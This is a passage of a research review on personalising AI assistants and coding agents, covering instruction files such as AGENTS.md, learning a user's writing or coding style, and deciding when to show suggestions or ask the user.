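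Jiang and Nam's repositories were early adopters. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The typical project had 818 words of instructions, and on average just over half of the statements were rules. About half of the projects with instructions told the agent to verify its work before calling it done. These figures are approximate, since a language model assigned the topics and a human reviewer agreed with it on the subject area less than half the time.

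Nearly three-quarters of the individual instructions came without a reason, which makes it harder for an agent to tell when an exception is sensible. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting the AI tool and 3.5% required it, so no single default would suit every project.

About 82% of these projects had edited their instructions after creating them. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 74% of AI configuration files never changed after the first version. Popular public projects may therefore have fewer outdated rules than most projects.

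### Whether the files help agents complete tasks

Some agents can write a first draft of the file. Claude Code's "/init" command, for example, examines the repository and records its build commands and conventions. Zarzycki found traces of commands like "/init" in 15.8% of projects with instructions.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether generated and human-written files improve results. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories, each time with no file, a generated file or the developers' own file. They also tested generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard benchmark of real GitHub issues. The repositories for those tasks had no developer-written files. A task counted as a success if the agent's code passed all the tests.

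Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the other tasks, while human-written files raised it by 2.4%. All three differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a gap between human-written and generated files was stronger (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

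The increase in cost was clearer. Generated files raised it by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the other tasks. Human-written files raised it by an average of 19%, calculated from the costs listed for each model. Agents with a file ran more tests and read more files. Most generated files included an overview of the repository, but this didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to instructions missing from the project's other documentation.

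Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller follow-up with newer models on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With so few tasks, the experiment would often have missed even a large effect, so it adds only modest support to the earlier result. In the runs that narrowly failed, Khatri found design or implementation mistakes that more information about the repository would not have prevented. The file did not change how many actions Codex took, so the extra cost that Gloaguen and colleagues measured may not always occur.

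### Why a preference can be invisible to the tests

Gloaguen and colleagues designed their tests to accept any implementation that solves the problem, and revised those that were too close to the original developers' solution. This is a fair way to measure success, but it doesn't measure whether the agent followed most preferences. An instruction file that leads an agent to make the small fix the developer wanted doesn't change the success rate if a rewrite would also have passed.

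The files changed how agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Some of this gap may reflect which repositories already used uv, but its size suggests that agents were not ignoring the files.

In one of Khatri's repositories, the instruction file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished about ten minutes sooner. The difference comes from only a handful of tasks and could be chance. A success rate would not measure it, but a developer waiting for the result would notice.

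### An instruction file for the Python developer

The Python developer's preferences apply to several repositories, so they belong in a personal file:

```
# How I like to work

- Fix a bug inside the function that contains it, if possible.
- Do not rename or reformat code unrelated to the task.
- Write new tests with pytest, unless the repository
  already uses another framework.
- Show me a plan before editing more than three files.
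- Run the tests before saying that the task is finished.
```

| Rule | Can software check it? |
|---|---|
| Fix inside the function | Partly. A script can list the functions that changed, but not whether they needed to change |
| No unrelated renaming or reformatting | Partly. A script can find renamed functions and changes in spacing, but a person may have to judge whether they relate to the task |
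| Use pytest | Yes. A script can see which framework the old and new tests import |
| Plan before editing more than three files | Mostly. The session log shows whether the agent sent a message first, but someone may have to judge whether it was a plan |
| Run the tests | Yes. The log records the command and its result |

Anthropic recommends rules that are concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". The three-file limit follows this advice, but it only approximates what the developer means by a small change. A necessary fix may touch five files, and an agent can stay within the limit while making extensive, poor changes to a single file.

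An instruction file is the wrong tool for a rule that must hold every time, because the model may not follow it. Anthropic suggests using a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point. For example, a hook could run the tests before every commit. For code style, Cursor advises using a linter, a program that checks code against style rules, instead of copying a style guide into the rules file. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines whether Claude Code's permissions and other built-in controls could replace the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md. An earlier study it cites found security content in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files.

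### Explicit settings or automatic inference

Koshchenko and colleagues at JetBrains, which makes programming tools and its own AI assistant, surveyed 56 people from the company's research panel to learn which controls developers want. All had at least three years of professional experience and had used AI coding tools for at least a year. Each rated 33 possible settings.

Overall, 72.6% of the ratings were "moderately useful" or "very useful", but participants thought their current tools had the setting in only 35.6% of cases. Choosing the model was the most popular (94.6% found it useful), followed by response length and programming language (both 91.1%). Preferred testing style, which would cover the developer's wish for pytest, and showing how confident the assistant is in a suggestion both reached 87.5%, although only about a fifth of participants believed their tools could show confidence.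 Far fewer wanted to tell the assistant their job title (35.7%) or their gender or pronouns (21.4%).

Seven participants then arranged the settings on a mock control panel. All of them wanted to set their code preferences once per project, and they often suggested configuration files for this. Some put the response length setting in the main settings, while others wanted it within easy reach during a chat.

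Koshchenko and colleagues base their case against automatic personalisation mainly on earlier research. An assistant that infers preferences may need access to private code and usage history, and it has little information about new users. People also find it easier to trust a tool they can predict and control. Some participants had a related concern and wanted to hide earlier messages so that a failed line of reasoning wouldn't bias the model.

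The survey did not ask developers to choose between a setting and an assistant that learns by itself, so it can't show that they prefer settings. Four of the seven people in the design sessions liked the idea of an assistant that picks the model automatically. Only 56 of the 3,000 people invited completed the survey, so the sample may also over-represent people who care about settings.

The main argument for having assistants infer preferences is that people can't write down preferences they haven't noticed. The toolmakers' advice reflects this. Cursor recommends adding a rule only after the agent keeps making the same mistake, and Anthropic suggests updating CLAUDE.md when the user types the same correction as in the previous session. Users often discover a rule when the assistant breaks it, and then have to record it themselves.

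Many users won't write instructions. Only 17.9% of the surveyed developers actively customised their AI tools, and 8.9% didn't know they could. GitHub promotes automatic memory, which writes rules from past sessions, partly as a way to reduce upkeep on instruction files.

Some preferences are also hard to put into words, even when the user is aware of them. The developer may recognise an excessive change immediately but struggle to define one in advance. The writer could probably find ten old e-mails to friends more easily than describe the tone of those e-mails.

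## Learning a personal style from existing texts and code

Most people who start using an assistant have already written many e-mails, reports or lines of code. An assistant can learn a user's style from this material before the user has reacted to any suggestions, and the user doesn't have to state any rules. However, an old e-mail reflects its topic and recipient as well as its author's style, so an assistant can easily mistake features that come from the topic or recipient for the author's style.

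### Mixing a personal model with a shared one

Gmail's Smart Compose, which offers to finish a sentence as the user types, personalised its suggestions several years before chat assistants became common. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, explain that Google trained one shared neural network on billions of messages. It then trained a much smaller model for each user on the e-mails that person had sent in the past few months. The small model was an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from how often it has followed the previous few words. At each step, the system mixed the two predictions:

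*p* = λ·*p*_personal + (1 − λ)·*p*_shared

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours the personal model. Suppose the writer usually ends e-mails to friends with "cheers" and has just typed "See you on Friday". With invented probabilities for two possible next words, the mixture works like this:

| Next word | Personal model | Shared model | Mixture, λ = 0.2 | Mixture, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
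| cheers | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| regards | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

When λ is 0.4, the probability of "cheers" is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23, which makes it more likely than "regards". The two words are equally likely when λ is about 0.34, and at 0.2 the shared model's choice, "regards", is more likely.

On real e-mails, a λ of 0.4 produced the most suggestions that exactly matched what users then wrote. After the launch, users clicked on suggestions about 6% more often, and exact matches rose by about 10%. Both figures are relative, so a click rate of 10% would have become 10.6%. In one test account, the shared model completed "Will this work for sm" as "small group?" and the personal model as "smartcompose." with a full stop. The mixture gave "smartcompose?", which combines the personal model's vocabulary with the shared model's better handling of the sentence.

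Ideally, λ would vary with the context, but Chen and colleagues kept it constant because suggestions had to appear within 60 milliseconds. An n-gram model also uses only the previous few words, so it would favour "cheers" even in an e-mail to the writer's manager. It can learn names and stock phrases, but not that the writer likes bullet points in notes.

### Retrieving relevant texts

An assistant can retrieve some of the user's earlier texts and include them in the prompt. *LaMP*, by Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, tests this with a benchmark of seven tasks. In three of them, the model chooses an answer, such as how many stars a user would give a product. In the other four, it writes a short text in the user's style: a news headline, the title of a research paper, the subject line of an e-mail, or a paraphrased tweet. Retrieval improved the scores by an average of 12.2% for an off-the-shelf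 model and 23.5% for a model fine-tuned to use the retrieved items. These averages cover all seven tasks, so they partly measure how well a model guesses star ratings.

For the four writing tasks, the benchmark uses ROUGE, which measures the overlap between the generated text and what the user wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Neither measures style directly. For example, if a user wrote "running late, see you at eight" to a friend, the stiff version "I am running late and will see you at eight" would score 0.75 on ROUGE-1, because its ten words include all six of the user's. "Bit behind, back around eight" sounds more like the user but would score 0.18, because it shares only one word.

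The e-mail task shows how this affects the results. The ROUGE-1 scores for subject lines, from a small fine-tuned model, were:

| Example in the prompt | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.379 |
| Random e-mail from any user | 0.473 |
| Random e-mail from the same user | 0.486 |
| Most relevant e-mail from the same user, by word matching | 0.586 |

Replacing a stranger's e-mail with one by the user added only 0.013, while choosing a relevant e-mail by the user added another 0.100. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding an e-mail on a similar topic, perhaps even one with some of the same words in its subject line, and relatively little from showing the model how the user writes. Salemi and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the 0.013 difference could be noise.

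*LongLaMP* (2024) extends the benchmark to longer texts. Retrieval raised ROUGE-1 by an average of 30.2% and ROUGE-L by 47.5%. These gains are larger than those on LaMP, but a long text by the same person also contains more names, facts and phrases to reuse, so the same doubt applies.

Standard retrieval looks for texts similar to the request, which aren't always the most useful ones. *Pearl* (Mysore, Lu and colleagues, 2024) trains the retriever to choose texts that improve the output. It first identifies past requests that would benefit from personalisation and the documents that would help with them. It then trains the retriever to score each document in proportion to the quality of the text that a language model writes when given that document.

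If even the highest-scoring document has a low score, the user has probably never written anything helpful for this request, and the system can have a language model revise the draft. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) also trains the retriever, and its best method beat the previous best LaMP results by an average of 5.5%.

### Summarising texts into a profile

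An assistant can have a language model read the user's history once, instead of retrieving texts for each request, and write a short profile called a preference description, such as "writes brief, informal e-mails to friends and signs off with 'cheers'". PROSE and similar methods refine these descriptions against a user's demonstrations or edits.

A summary can capture a habit that appears across a hundred e-mails but isn't obvious in any one of them, though it can also lose details that are hard to describe, such as the rhythm of someone's sentences. *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (2026) reports that short profiles did as well as retrieval at choosing between categories but not at predicting numbers.

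LaMP is still the usual test for these methods, but its e-mail data are not public, so researchers often skip one of the tasks closest to everyday writing assistance. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026), for example, covers only the other six tasks for this reason. The average history per user ranges from about 16 tweets to more than 180 product reviews.

### Training an adapter for each person

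The third approach stores a user's habits in the weights of a small adapter. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called OPPU, for "One PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) Per User". OPPU first trains a shared model to do the task using other people's data, then trains a separate adapter on each user's history. If the history contains both inputs and outputs, such as articles and their headlines, the adapter learns to produce the user's output from the input. If it contains only finished texts, such as tweets, the adapter learns to predict the next word.

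Tan and colleagues compared the three approaches on the 100 users with the longest histories in each LaMP task. The first three rows below show ROUGE-1, and the other two show the share of correct answers.

| Task | No personalisation | Four retrieved items | Written profile | Adapter | Adapter and four retrieved items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
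| Paper titles | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.486 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweets | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.542 | 0.539 | 0.581 |
| Film tags | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.534 | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| Citations | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.756 | 0.683 | 0.723 |

The adapter alone beat retrieval only for paper titles. It was most useful when added to retrieval, which it improved in all five tasks. Every method's gains on headlines were tiny, and readers probably wouldn't notice them.

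The adapter had a clearer advantage when the user's history wasn't very relevant. Tan and colleagues repeated some tests with only the 100 past items least similar to the current request. For paper titles, the score with one retrieved item fell from 0.505 to 0.475, which was no better than the score without personalisation. The adapter's score fell from 0.519 to 0.493. An adapter may therefore suit a writer starting on an unfamiliar subject, with no similar text to retrieve.

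*Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024), a system for writing e-mails, applies the same idea to longer texts. Sent mail contains the finished e-mails but not the requests an assistant would have received, so Panza uses a technique called reverse instructions. A language model reads each e-mail and writes a request that could have led to it, such as "Write an email to Joanne to set up a meeting on Wednesday". Training on these pairs teaches a model with about eight billion parameters to turn short requests into e-mails in the user's style.

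The training usually takes less than an hour on one consumer graphics card, and a laptop can then write an average e-mail in about six seconds. Nothing has to leave the user's computer. With only 25 e-mails, the models reached about 90% of their eventual score on BLEU, another measure of word overlap. With 75 to 100, they essentially matched models trained on the full sets.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues also had six volunteers train models on their own mail and rate the resulting e-mails from 1 (not useful) to 3 (very useful). The adapter version averaged 2.65, compared with 2.10 for an untrained model that retrieved old e-mails. In another study, acquaintances of the writers looked for e-mails that a computer might have written. They suspected 24% of the genuine e-mails, 28% of those from fully trained models, 32% from models trained on just 75 e-mails and 64% from an untrained model. Each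 figure is based on only 25 e-mails, so the first three are too close to rank, but the untrained model's is much higher.

The same result makes impersonation easier. Anyone who obtains 75 of a person's e-mails, from a leak or a public mailing list, could train a model to imitate that person fairly convincingly. Nicolicioiu and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which let recipients verify who sent a message.

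Combining an adapter with retrieval also caused a problem for Panza. When the trained model's prompt included old e-mails, its draft shared fewer words with the e-mail the user actually wrote, apparently because it copied too much from the old ones. Including retrieved e-mails during training helped the model learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

### Data, cost, privacy and correction

The three approaches make different demands on users and on the companies that run assistants.

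| | Retrieval | Written profile | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | One relevant text can help | Enough texts to show a pattern | About 75 to 100 e-mails for Panza, and often hundreds of items for OPPU |
| Cost per user | Search and a longer prompt for every request | One summary, then a few extra sentences per request | Training, plus storing and loading separate weights |
| Privacy | The model receives extracts from private texts | The model receives a summary, but something has to read the originals first | The data can stay with the user if training is local |
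| Correcting a mistake | Delete or replace a text | Edit a sentence | Change the data and train again |

Salemi and colleagues share Gao and colleagues' objection that training for each user takes too many resources. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues avoid separate training runs by training one additional network, a hypernetwork, that takes a user's profile and directly outputs the weights of an adapter. This could also make corrections easier, because a new adapter requires only a new profile.

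Privacy depends as much on where the software runs as on the method. An adapter on a company's servers is derived from private texts, and Tan and colleagues warn that a personalised model might reveal personal details in its output. An adapter is also trained on the user's whole history, including habits they have dropped. The user can delete an old, overly formal e-mail from a retrieval system, but can't remove its influence from a trained adapter without retraining.

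### Learning a programmer's style

Some of a person's coding style is easy to specify. *MPCODER* (Dai, Yao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes syntax style, such as indentation, spacing and capitalisation, from semantic style, such as the choice of meaningful names and design patterns. The paper's system, MPCoder, learns the two separately and serves many users with one model.

For syntax style, MPCoder uses 25 attributes identified with Checkstyle, a program that checks Java code against formatting rules. It learns a vector for each attribute, shared by all users. During training, the model receives two pieces of code whose lists of attributes differ by one attribute, and has to name and explain the difference. For semantic style, the model learns another set of vectors for each user from that user's code. A contrastive objective makes representations of the same user more similar and those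 of different users less similar.

When MPCoder generates code, it combines a style-specific prediction with the general model's prediction. The formula has the same form as Smart Compose's, but a small network recalculates the weight at every step instead of leaving it constant. Personal style can therefore count for more in a variable name than in a keyword that the language requires. Each new user adds about 20,000 parameters to a model of almost seven billion.

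To measure style, Dai and colleagues describe each piece of code by how far it violates 24 rules on structure, formatting and naming, which gives a vector *c*. Their Coding Style Score then compares the generated code with the user's own:

score = 1 − *D*_JS(*c*_generated, *c*_user)

*D*_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Code with very different habits can still score fairly high. For example, if there are only two rules, and the user's code violates them at rates of 0.8 and 0.2 while the generated code violates them at 0.2 and 0.8, the habits are nearly opposite, but the score is about 0.72 (with base-2 logarithms).

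The data came from a teaching platform where students solve Java exercises. For 50 users with an average of 115 solutions each, MPCoder scored 64.5 out of 100. The unmodified model scored 48.7, and a method that trains part of the model separately for each user scored 64.1, so MPCoder's main advantage here was that it used fewer resources. For 1,121 users with about 31 solutions each, MPCoder scored 66.2 and separate training scored 61.1. In this second group, however, personalisation reduced the share of standard test problems the model solved from 30.5% to 26.2%.

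Five people also compared pairs of programs, and their choices ranked the methods in the same order as the score. But the score relies on rules that a checking tool can apply, so it measures formatting better than the semantic style the personal vectors are meant to capture. An automatic formatter could improve some of the same scores without learning anything about the user.

*Style2Code* (2025) criticises MPCoder for using fixed, handmade style measures and for needing a lot of code from each user, which makes it hard to serve new users. *Style2Code* aims to learn style representations that carry over to new users without retraining.

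A coding agent may be able to learn a repository's style with simpler methods, because it can read the surrounding files. In Xu and Wu's experiment, one extra sentence got agents to follow the existing code most of the time, although the conventions were simple.

Finished code doesn't show every preference. The Python developer's test files would show that the developer uses pytest, but not that he or she prefers small changes. To learn that, an assistant would have to check the commit history for how much code the developer usually changes to fix a bug.

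### Imitating ordinary writers

Language models are trained on a great deal of text by and about famous authors, which makes those authors easier to imitate than ordinary users. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 400 everyday authors in four genres. Each model received five texts by an author and a summary of a sixth, and had to write the sixth in the author's style. For comparison, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

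The researchers used four automatic measures:

- An attribution classifier names the five most likely authors of a text.
- A verification classifier decides whether the same person wrote two texts.
- A style model compares countable features, such as types of words and sentence patterns, with those in the author's other texts.
- GPTZero, a commercial detector, estimates whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

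The table shows how much genre affected the results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the stronger models in the test. The three middle columns give the share of texts for which the classifier ranked the real author in its top five.

| Genre | Author's real texts | Model, no examples | Model, five examples | Model with five examples, judged human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95% | 88% | 92% | 20% |
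| E-mails | 80% | 29% | 60% | 54% |
| Forum posts | 90% | 19% | 36% | 21% |
| Blog posts | 96% | 20% | 44% | 19% |

For news articles, the classifier put the right journalist among its top five 88% of the time even when the model had seen no examples of that journalist's writing. Random guessing among 50 journalists would give 10%. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to topic, because each journalist tends to cover particular subjects and the summary reveals the subject. Adding examples raised the figure by only four percentage points. Examples helped much more with e-mails, but that gain may reflect names and recurring subjects as well as style.

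The measures also disagree. In a follow-up on part of the data, averaged over three models, the style model matched generated blog posts to the right author 83% of the time, about as often as real posts (82%). The verification classifier attributed only 19% of the same posts to the right author. Either the countable features miss much of what makes a blogger recognisable, or the verification classifier responds to something other than style. GPTZero classified under 1% of GPT-4o's news, forum and blog texts as human, far fewer than Gemini's, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because it is better at detecting OpenAI's models.

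Giving the models more examples, up to ten, hardly helped. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text, which is roughly what retrieval does, made attribution much worse. For e-mails, attribution fell from 69% to 36%, although the style model's result barely changed (72% to 70%). Wang and colleagues suggest that texts on one topic show too little of an author's range. Alternatively, random examples may introduce the author's other favourite subjects into the new text, which the classifier then recognises. In that case, the same-topic examples didn't harm the style.

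The six models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are much more capable, so these percentages probably underestimate what an assistant can do today. But using a newer model doesn't fix problems with the measurements. *Less Is Personal* (2026), for example, uses the recent Qwen3.5-9B but still scores its headlines, titles and tweets by ROUGE.

Word overlap can show whether a generated e-mail has the right content, but it is a very poor measure of whose style the e-mail is in. In the Panza study, Nicolicioiu and colleagues had models trained to imitate different people answer the same requests, then compared the results with one person's real e-mails. Every model got essentially the same scores on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap. MAUVE, which compares two whole collections of text, was between 0.6 and 1.0 when the model imitated the person who wrote the e-mails and close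 to 0 otherwise.

Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025) argue that only the person who requested a personalised text can reliably judge it, but that bringing the same people back for every study is impractical. Their alternative, ExPerT, uses a language model to split the generated text and the user's real text into separate points, match them, and compare the content and writing style of each pair. Unlike ROUGE, it gives reasons for its scores, but these come from a language model, and the user may disagree with them.

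## Deciding during the work when to suggest, act or wait

An assistant that has learned a user's style can still interrupt at the wrong moment. Some developers want a suggestion at every pause, while others want to finish their thought first. Some want an agent to ask before each change, while others only want to see the result. These working preferences can change within an hour, for example when a developer switches from writing new code to looking for a bug.

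### When a suggestion is worth reading

Reading a suggestion takes time, so an assistant should show it only if the expected saving is larger than that cost. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, express this as a formula. Suppose the programmer will accept the suggestion with probability *p*. If the assistant shows it, the expected time to get the code written is

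*t*_wait + *t*_read + *p*·*t*_edit + (1 − *p*)·*t*_write

Here *t*_wait is the time spent waiting for the suggestion, *t*_read the time to read and check it, *t*_edit the time to edit it after accepting, and *t*_write the time to write the code by hand. Without the suggestion, the total is simply *t*_write. If a rejected suggestion neither helps nor hinders the writing that follows, showing it saves time when

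*p* > (*t*_wait + *t*_read) / (*t*_write − *t*_edit)

Suppose the Python developer needs 20 seconds to write a test by hand, 3 seconds to read a suggested one and 5 seconds to fix it after accepting. If the suggestion appears instantly, the threshold is 3/15, or 20%. With a 30% chance of acceptance, the expected time is 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 18.5 seconds, which saves 1.5 seconds. With a 10% chance, it is 21.5 seconds, so the developer would be better off without the suggestion. For someone who needs 6 seconds to read the suggestion and get back to work, the threshold rises to 40%.

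Most of these quantities are hard to estimate. Mozannar and colleagues' best model of reading time explained only 13% of the variation, so they predicted only the chance of acceptance and set the threshold according to how many useful suggestions they were willing to lose.

### Hiding suggestions that users would reject

Their data came from 535 people at Microsoft who wrote Python with Copilot over two weeks in their normal work. Copilot showed them 168,807 suggestions, and they accepted about a fifth. The method has three steps:

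1. When the programmer pauses, a small model estimates the chance of acceptance from the code and the programmer's recent actions. If the answer is clear enough, the system decides at once and doesn't generate a suggestion it would only hide.
2. Otherwise, Copilot generates a suggestion, and another model makes a better estimate that also uses the suggestion's content and length.
3. The system hides the suggestion if the estimate is below a threshold. The programmer should still be able to see it by pressing a key.

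The model in step 1 ranked a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one 63% of the time, and the model in step 2 did so about 80% of the time. Adding the programmer's identity to the step 2 model's input and training it on that person's other sessions raised this only from 78.0% to 79.5%, so most of what it learned applied to programmers in general.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on logs they had kept out of training, in which programmers accepted 22.5% of suggestions. The table gives the results for two possible settings as numbers per 1,000 suggestions.

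| | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 253 | 529 |
| Hidden, and the programmer had rejected it | 240 | 483 |
| Hidden, but the programmer had accepted it | 13 | 46 |
| Share of all accepted suggestions lost | 6% | 20% |

Programmers didn't use 91% of the suggestions that the aggressive setting hides, but it also hides a fifth of the suggestions they did use. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the setting would raise the acceptance rate to 45.6%, which they expect is an overestimate. Subtracting all 46 lost suggestions gives about 38%. The test also can't show how programmers would have behaved with fewer suggestions, or whether they would have finished sooner.

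Whether programmers accept a suggestion seems to depend heavily on what they are doing at the time. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled their activity at each suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. This may overstate the effect, because the programmers already knew which suggestions they had accepted when they labelled their activity.

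### Why acceptance is a poor guide to what to suggest

Mozannar and colleagues found that generating several suggestions and showing the one with the highest predicted chance of acceptance can favour very short ones. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each off at every possible point, and had a model trained on acceptance choose which version to display, where the ideal choice was always the full solution.

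When the model saw only the problem description, it chose short and long fragments almost equally often. When it also saw the first one to three lines of the solution, it chose a fragment from the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it chose a single token, which is a word or part of one. A single line is more likely to be right than a whole function, so an assistant can increase its acceptance rate by offering code in tiny pieces. The programmer then has to make many more decisions to get the same code. Some of the model's bias toward short fragments may come from its training data, which consisted only of Copilot's own suggestions.

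Counting how much code users keep reduces this problem because a one-word suggestion adds little to the count. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% increase in accepted and retained characters and a 12% increase in acceptance rate.

### Copilot's early filter

Copilot already had a simple filter of this kind. The programmer thakkarparth007 reconstructed it in *copilot internals* from version 1.57 of the VS Code extension, so the details are an outsider's reading of the code and describe only that period. Before requesting an inline suggestion, the extension calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language, whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, how long ago that was, and the last character before the cursor. If the score was below 15%, the extension sent no request.

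The formula was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. Text ending in an opening bracket had a weight of 0.932, and text ending in a closing bracket had one of −0.999, so all else being equal, the odds were about seven times higher after an opening bracket, where the programmer still has something to fill in. The filter did not apply when users opened a separate panel to ask for suggestions.

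GitHub (2023) confirmed that the extension used a small model of this sort and credited it with a 4.5% reduction in unwanted suggestions. Cursor instead trains its completion model on users' reactions, so that the model itself learns when to suggest nothing.

### Waiting for a pause

An assistant can also reduce interruptions by waiting longer before it suggests anything. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, built a VS Code extension that adjusted this delay once a minute, shortening it if the developer's recent acceptance rate was high and lengthening it if the rate was low. A language model also classified the developer's activity as writing code or debugging. The delay stayed within 0.8 to 1.4 seconds for writing and 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for debugging, and it changed by at most 0.1 seconds per minute.

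Nine developers used the extension regularly over two months.

| Delay | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Dismissed within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fixed for the day, 0.6 to 1.4 seconds | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement came from having any delay at all. The further gain from adapting the delay was barely significant (p = 0.045), and even that result depends on treating suggestions to the same nine people as independent. The developers also tried the three versions one after another, so their habits may have changed between versions.

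The drop in instant dismissals explains little of the improvement, since removing all of them from the first period would raise its acceptance rate only to 5.3%. Developers may be more willing to read a suggestion after a real pause, or the extra code they have typed may lead to better suggestions.

### Timing suggestions for writers

Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, studied the same trade-off for ordinary text. They gave an autocomplete system a reward equal to the typing time it saved, minus the time the writer spent looking at the suggestion. For a suggestion of *n* characters, measured in the time it takes to write one character, the reward is:

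- *n* − α*n* − β if the writer accepts it
- −α*n* − β if the writer ignores it
- 0 if the system shows nothing

They initially assumed that writing a character takes 521 milliseconds, reading one takes 40, and moving the eyes to the suggestion and back takes 60, which makes α about 0.08 and β about 0.12. A correct eight-letter suggestion then saves about as much time as it takes to write 7.3 characters, and a wrong one wastes the time it takes to write about 0.7. Showing an eight-letter suggestion therefore saves time on average if it has more than a 9% chance of being right.

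The system can also wait. If the writer has typed "th", the next word might be "this" or "they", and one more letter would show which. Chitnis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train systems that account for such future opportunities. They tested the systems on a simulated writer who never made typing errors and accepted every correct suggestion. The best system earned an average reward of 9.37 per sentence, compared with 9.27 for a simple rule that showed any word with a probability above 30%. The difference was within the margin of error.

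Chitnis and colleagues then measured how much reading suggestions slowed typing. Nine people typed 42 given sentences with and without suggestions. A suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds if it was correct and 50 if it was wrong. Longer suggestions caused no more delay, although the simulation had assumed 380 milliseconds for eight letters. The simulation's figures were for a handwriting device, which partly explains the difference. When the simulation was run with the measured delays, the best policy was to show a suggestion every time.

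Earlier research cited by Chitnis and colleagues found that people often like suggestions that slow them down, because the suggestions save effort. Typing speed is therefore a poor substitute for asking writers what they prefer. The participants were also copying sentences, so a wrong suggestion couldn't change what they wanted to say. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, suggestions had changed what people wanted to say when they composed their own essays.

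### When an agent should ask

An agent has to choose whether to go ahead, explain what it is doing, or stop and ask. If answering a question takes the developer 30 seconds and undoing an unwanted change takes ten minutes, asking saves time on average when the developer is more than 5% likely to object. The Python developer's rule about showing a plan before editing more than three files approximates this calculation with a fixed threshold.

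Some people want to stay involved in the work, so time isn't the only consideration. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025), 20 people used two assistants in a spreadsheet and a design program. One automated whole tasks, and the other automated only trivial steps and guided users through the rest. Participants felt more in control with the guided version, especially in exploratory and creative work, but full automation saved time on simpler visual tasks.

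*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 kinds of preference about how an agent interacts, with 31 possible settings, and groups them into four categories.

| Category | What users may differ on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and auditability | How much to see of the agent's tools, their settings and its sources | See which tool the agent will use and why, or only the result |
| Interaction pace and flow | Confirmations, questions, level of detail and order of work | Confirm every action, a group of actions or none |
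| Strategy and initiative | Whether the agent acts unprompted and how many options it tries | Let the agent act within the task, or have it wait for a go-ahead |
| Robustness and adaptability | What happens after an error | Retry silently, or report the error and ask first |

To test whether agents can infer these preferences, Li and colleagues gave a simulated user one setting and told it to act accordingly without stating the preference. Agents had to use explicit commands for actions such as asking for confirmation, which made it easier to compare their behaviour with the desired behaviour. Four models did the tasks with and without an example of an earlier conversation that hinted at the preference.

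With the example, LLM judges' scores for matching the user's preference rose by 18.5% on average, from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. Scores for user experience rose by 7.6%, or about 0.27 points. The improvement in preference matching ranged from 4.1% for Kimi K2 to 32.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. It was generally smaller for initiative and error handling than for transparency, so it was easier for agents to adjust what they showed than to adjust when they acted.

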